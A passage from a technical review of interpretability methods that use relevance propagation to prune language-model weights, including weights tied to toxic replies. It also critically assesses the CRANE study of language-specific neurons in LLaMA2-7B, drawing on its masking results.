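They average these scores over a set of reference texts and set the lowest-scoring weights to zero. The choice of texts determines what the remaining weights are for:

- With general text, such as Wikipedia articles, pruning compresses the model.
- With examples of one task, such as IOI, it leaves a circuit for that task. They keep pruning as long as performance on the task stays above a chosen threshold.
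- With examples of unwanted behaviour, such as toxic replies, they compare the scores with those from general text and remove the weights that matter mainly for the unwanted behaviour.

Researchers report that pruning weights selected with LRP can shrink a model substantially with little loss of performance, and can correct toxic output without further training. Unlike a circuit of activations, a pruned model is the same for every input, so researchers can test it on new prompts.

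A successful pruning experiment shows that the remaining weights are enough for the task, but not that all of them are needed or that they are the only set that would work. A large model may have many sets of weights that are enough for a narrow task. The order of removal also matters. If the scores keep their signs, pruning from the lowest score up first removes the weights that oppose the behaviour. The remaining circuit could then exaggerate the behaviour, as MAttr's circuits do.

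### Masking the neurons for a language

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) use AttnLRP to look for neurons that LLaMA2-7B needs for a particular language. Earlier work mostly looked for neurons that are more active in one language than in others. Le and Li object that the model may not need such neurons, so they select neurons by relevance and then test them by masking, which means setting them to zero.

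The method collects relevance scores for every neuron over many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, then selects neurons whose scores have high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others. Kurtosis measures how much a distribution depends on rare extreme values, so this is an odd way to look for neurons that a language needs. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron that alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 matters for every text, but it is less likely to be selected because its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible.

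The masking results are mixed. Le and Li measured accuracy on one multiple-choice benchmark per language, and the table gives the loss in percentage points. Their own score, LangSpec-F1, is high when masking causes a large loss in the target language and small losses in other languages.

| Neurons masked | Loss in target language | Largest loss in another language | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
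| English, by relevance | 11.0 | 9.1 (Vietnamese) | 0.33 |
| English, random | 3.3 | 2.9 (Chinese) | 0.13 |
| Vietnamese, by relevance | 14.9 | 10.6 (English) | 0.47 |
| Vietnamese, random | 1.2 | 2.0 (Chinese) | 0.06 |
| Chinese, by relevance | 1.6 | 3.8 (Vietnamese) | 0.08 |
| Chinese, random | 3.1 | 2.0 (English) | 0.15 |

Masking the Vietnamese neurons gives the best result, with accuracy falling from 37.2% to 22.3%. The Chinese neurons fail the test, since masking them hurts Chinese less than masking random neurons does, and less than it hurts Vietnamese. Le and Li nevertheless write that their method consistently scores higher than the baselines. LAPE, an activation-based method, did score close to zero for all three languages, so the neurons chosen by relevance had larger effects for English and Vietnamese.

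Even the Vietnamese result is less selective than it looks. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The unmodified model scored only 12 points above guessing in Vietnamese, and masking removed that whole advantage. But masking also removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English and two thirds of it in Chinese. The masked neurons seem to help with multiple-choice questions in general as well as with Vietnamese. These two effects would be easier to separate using a Vietnamese task on which the unmodified model does well.
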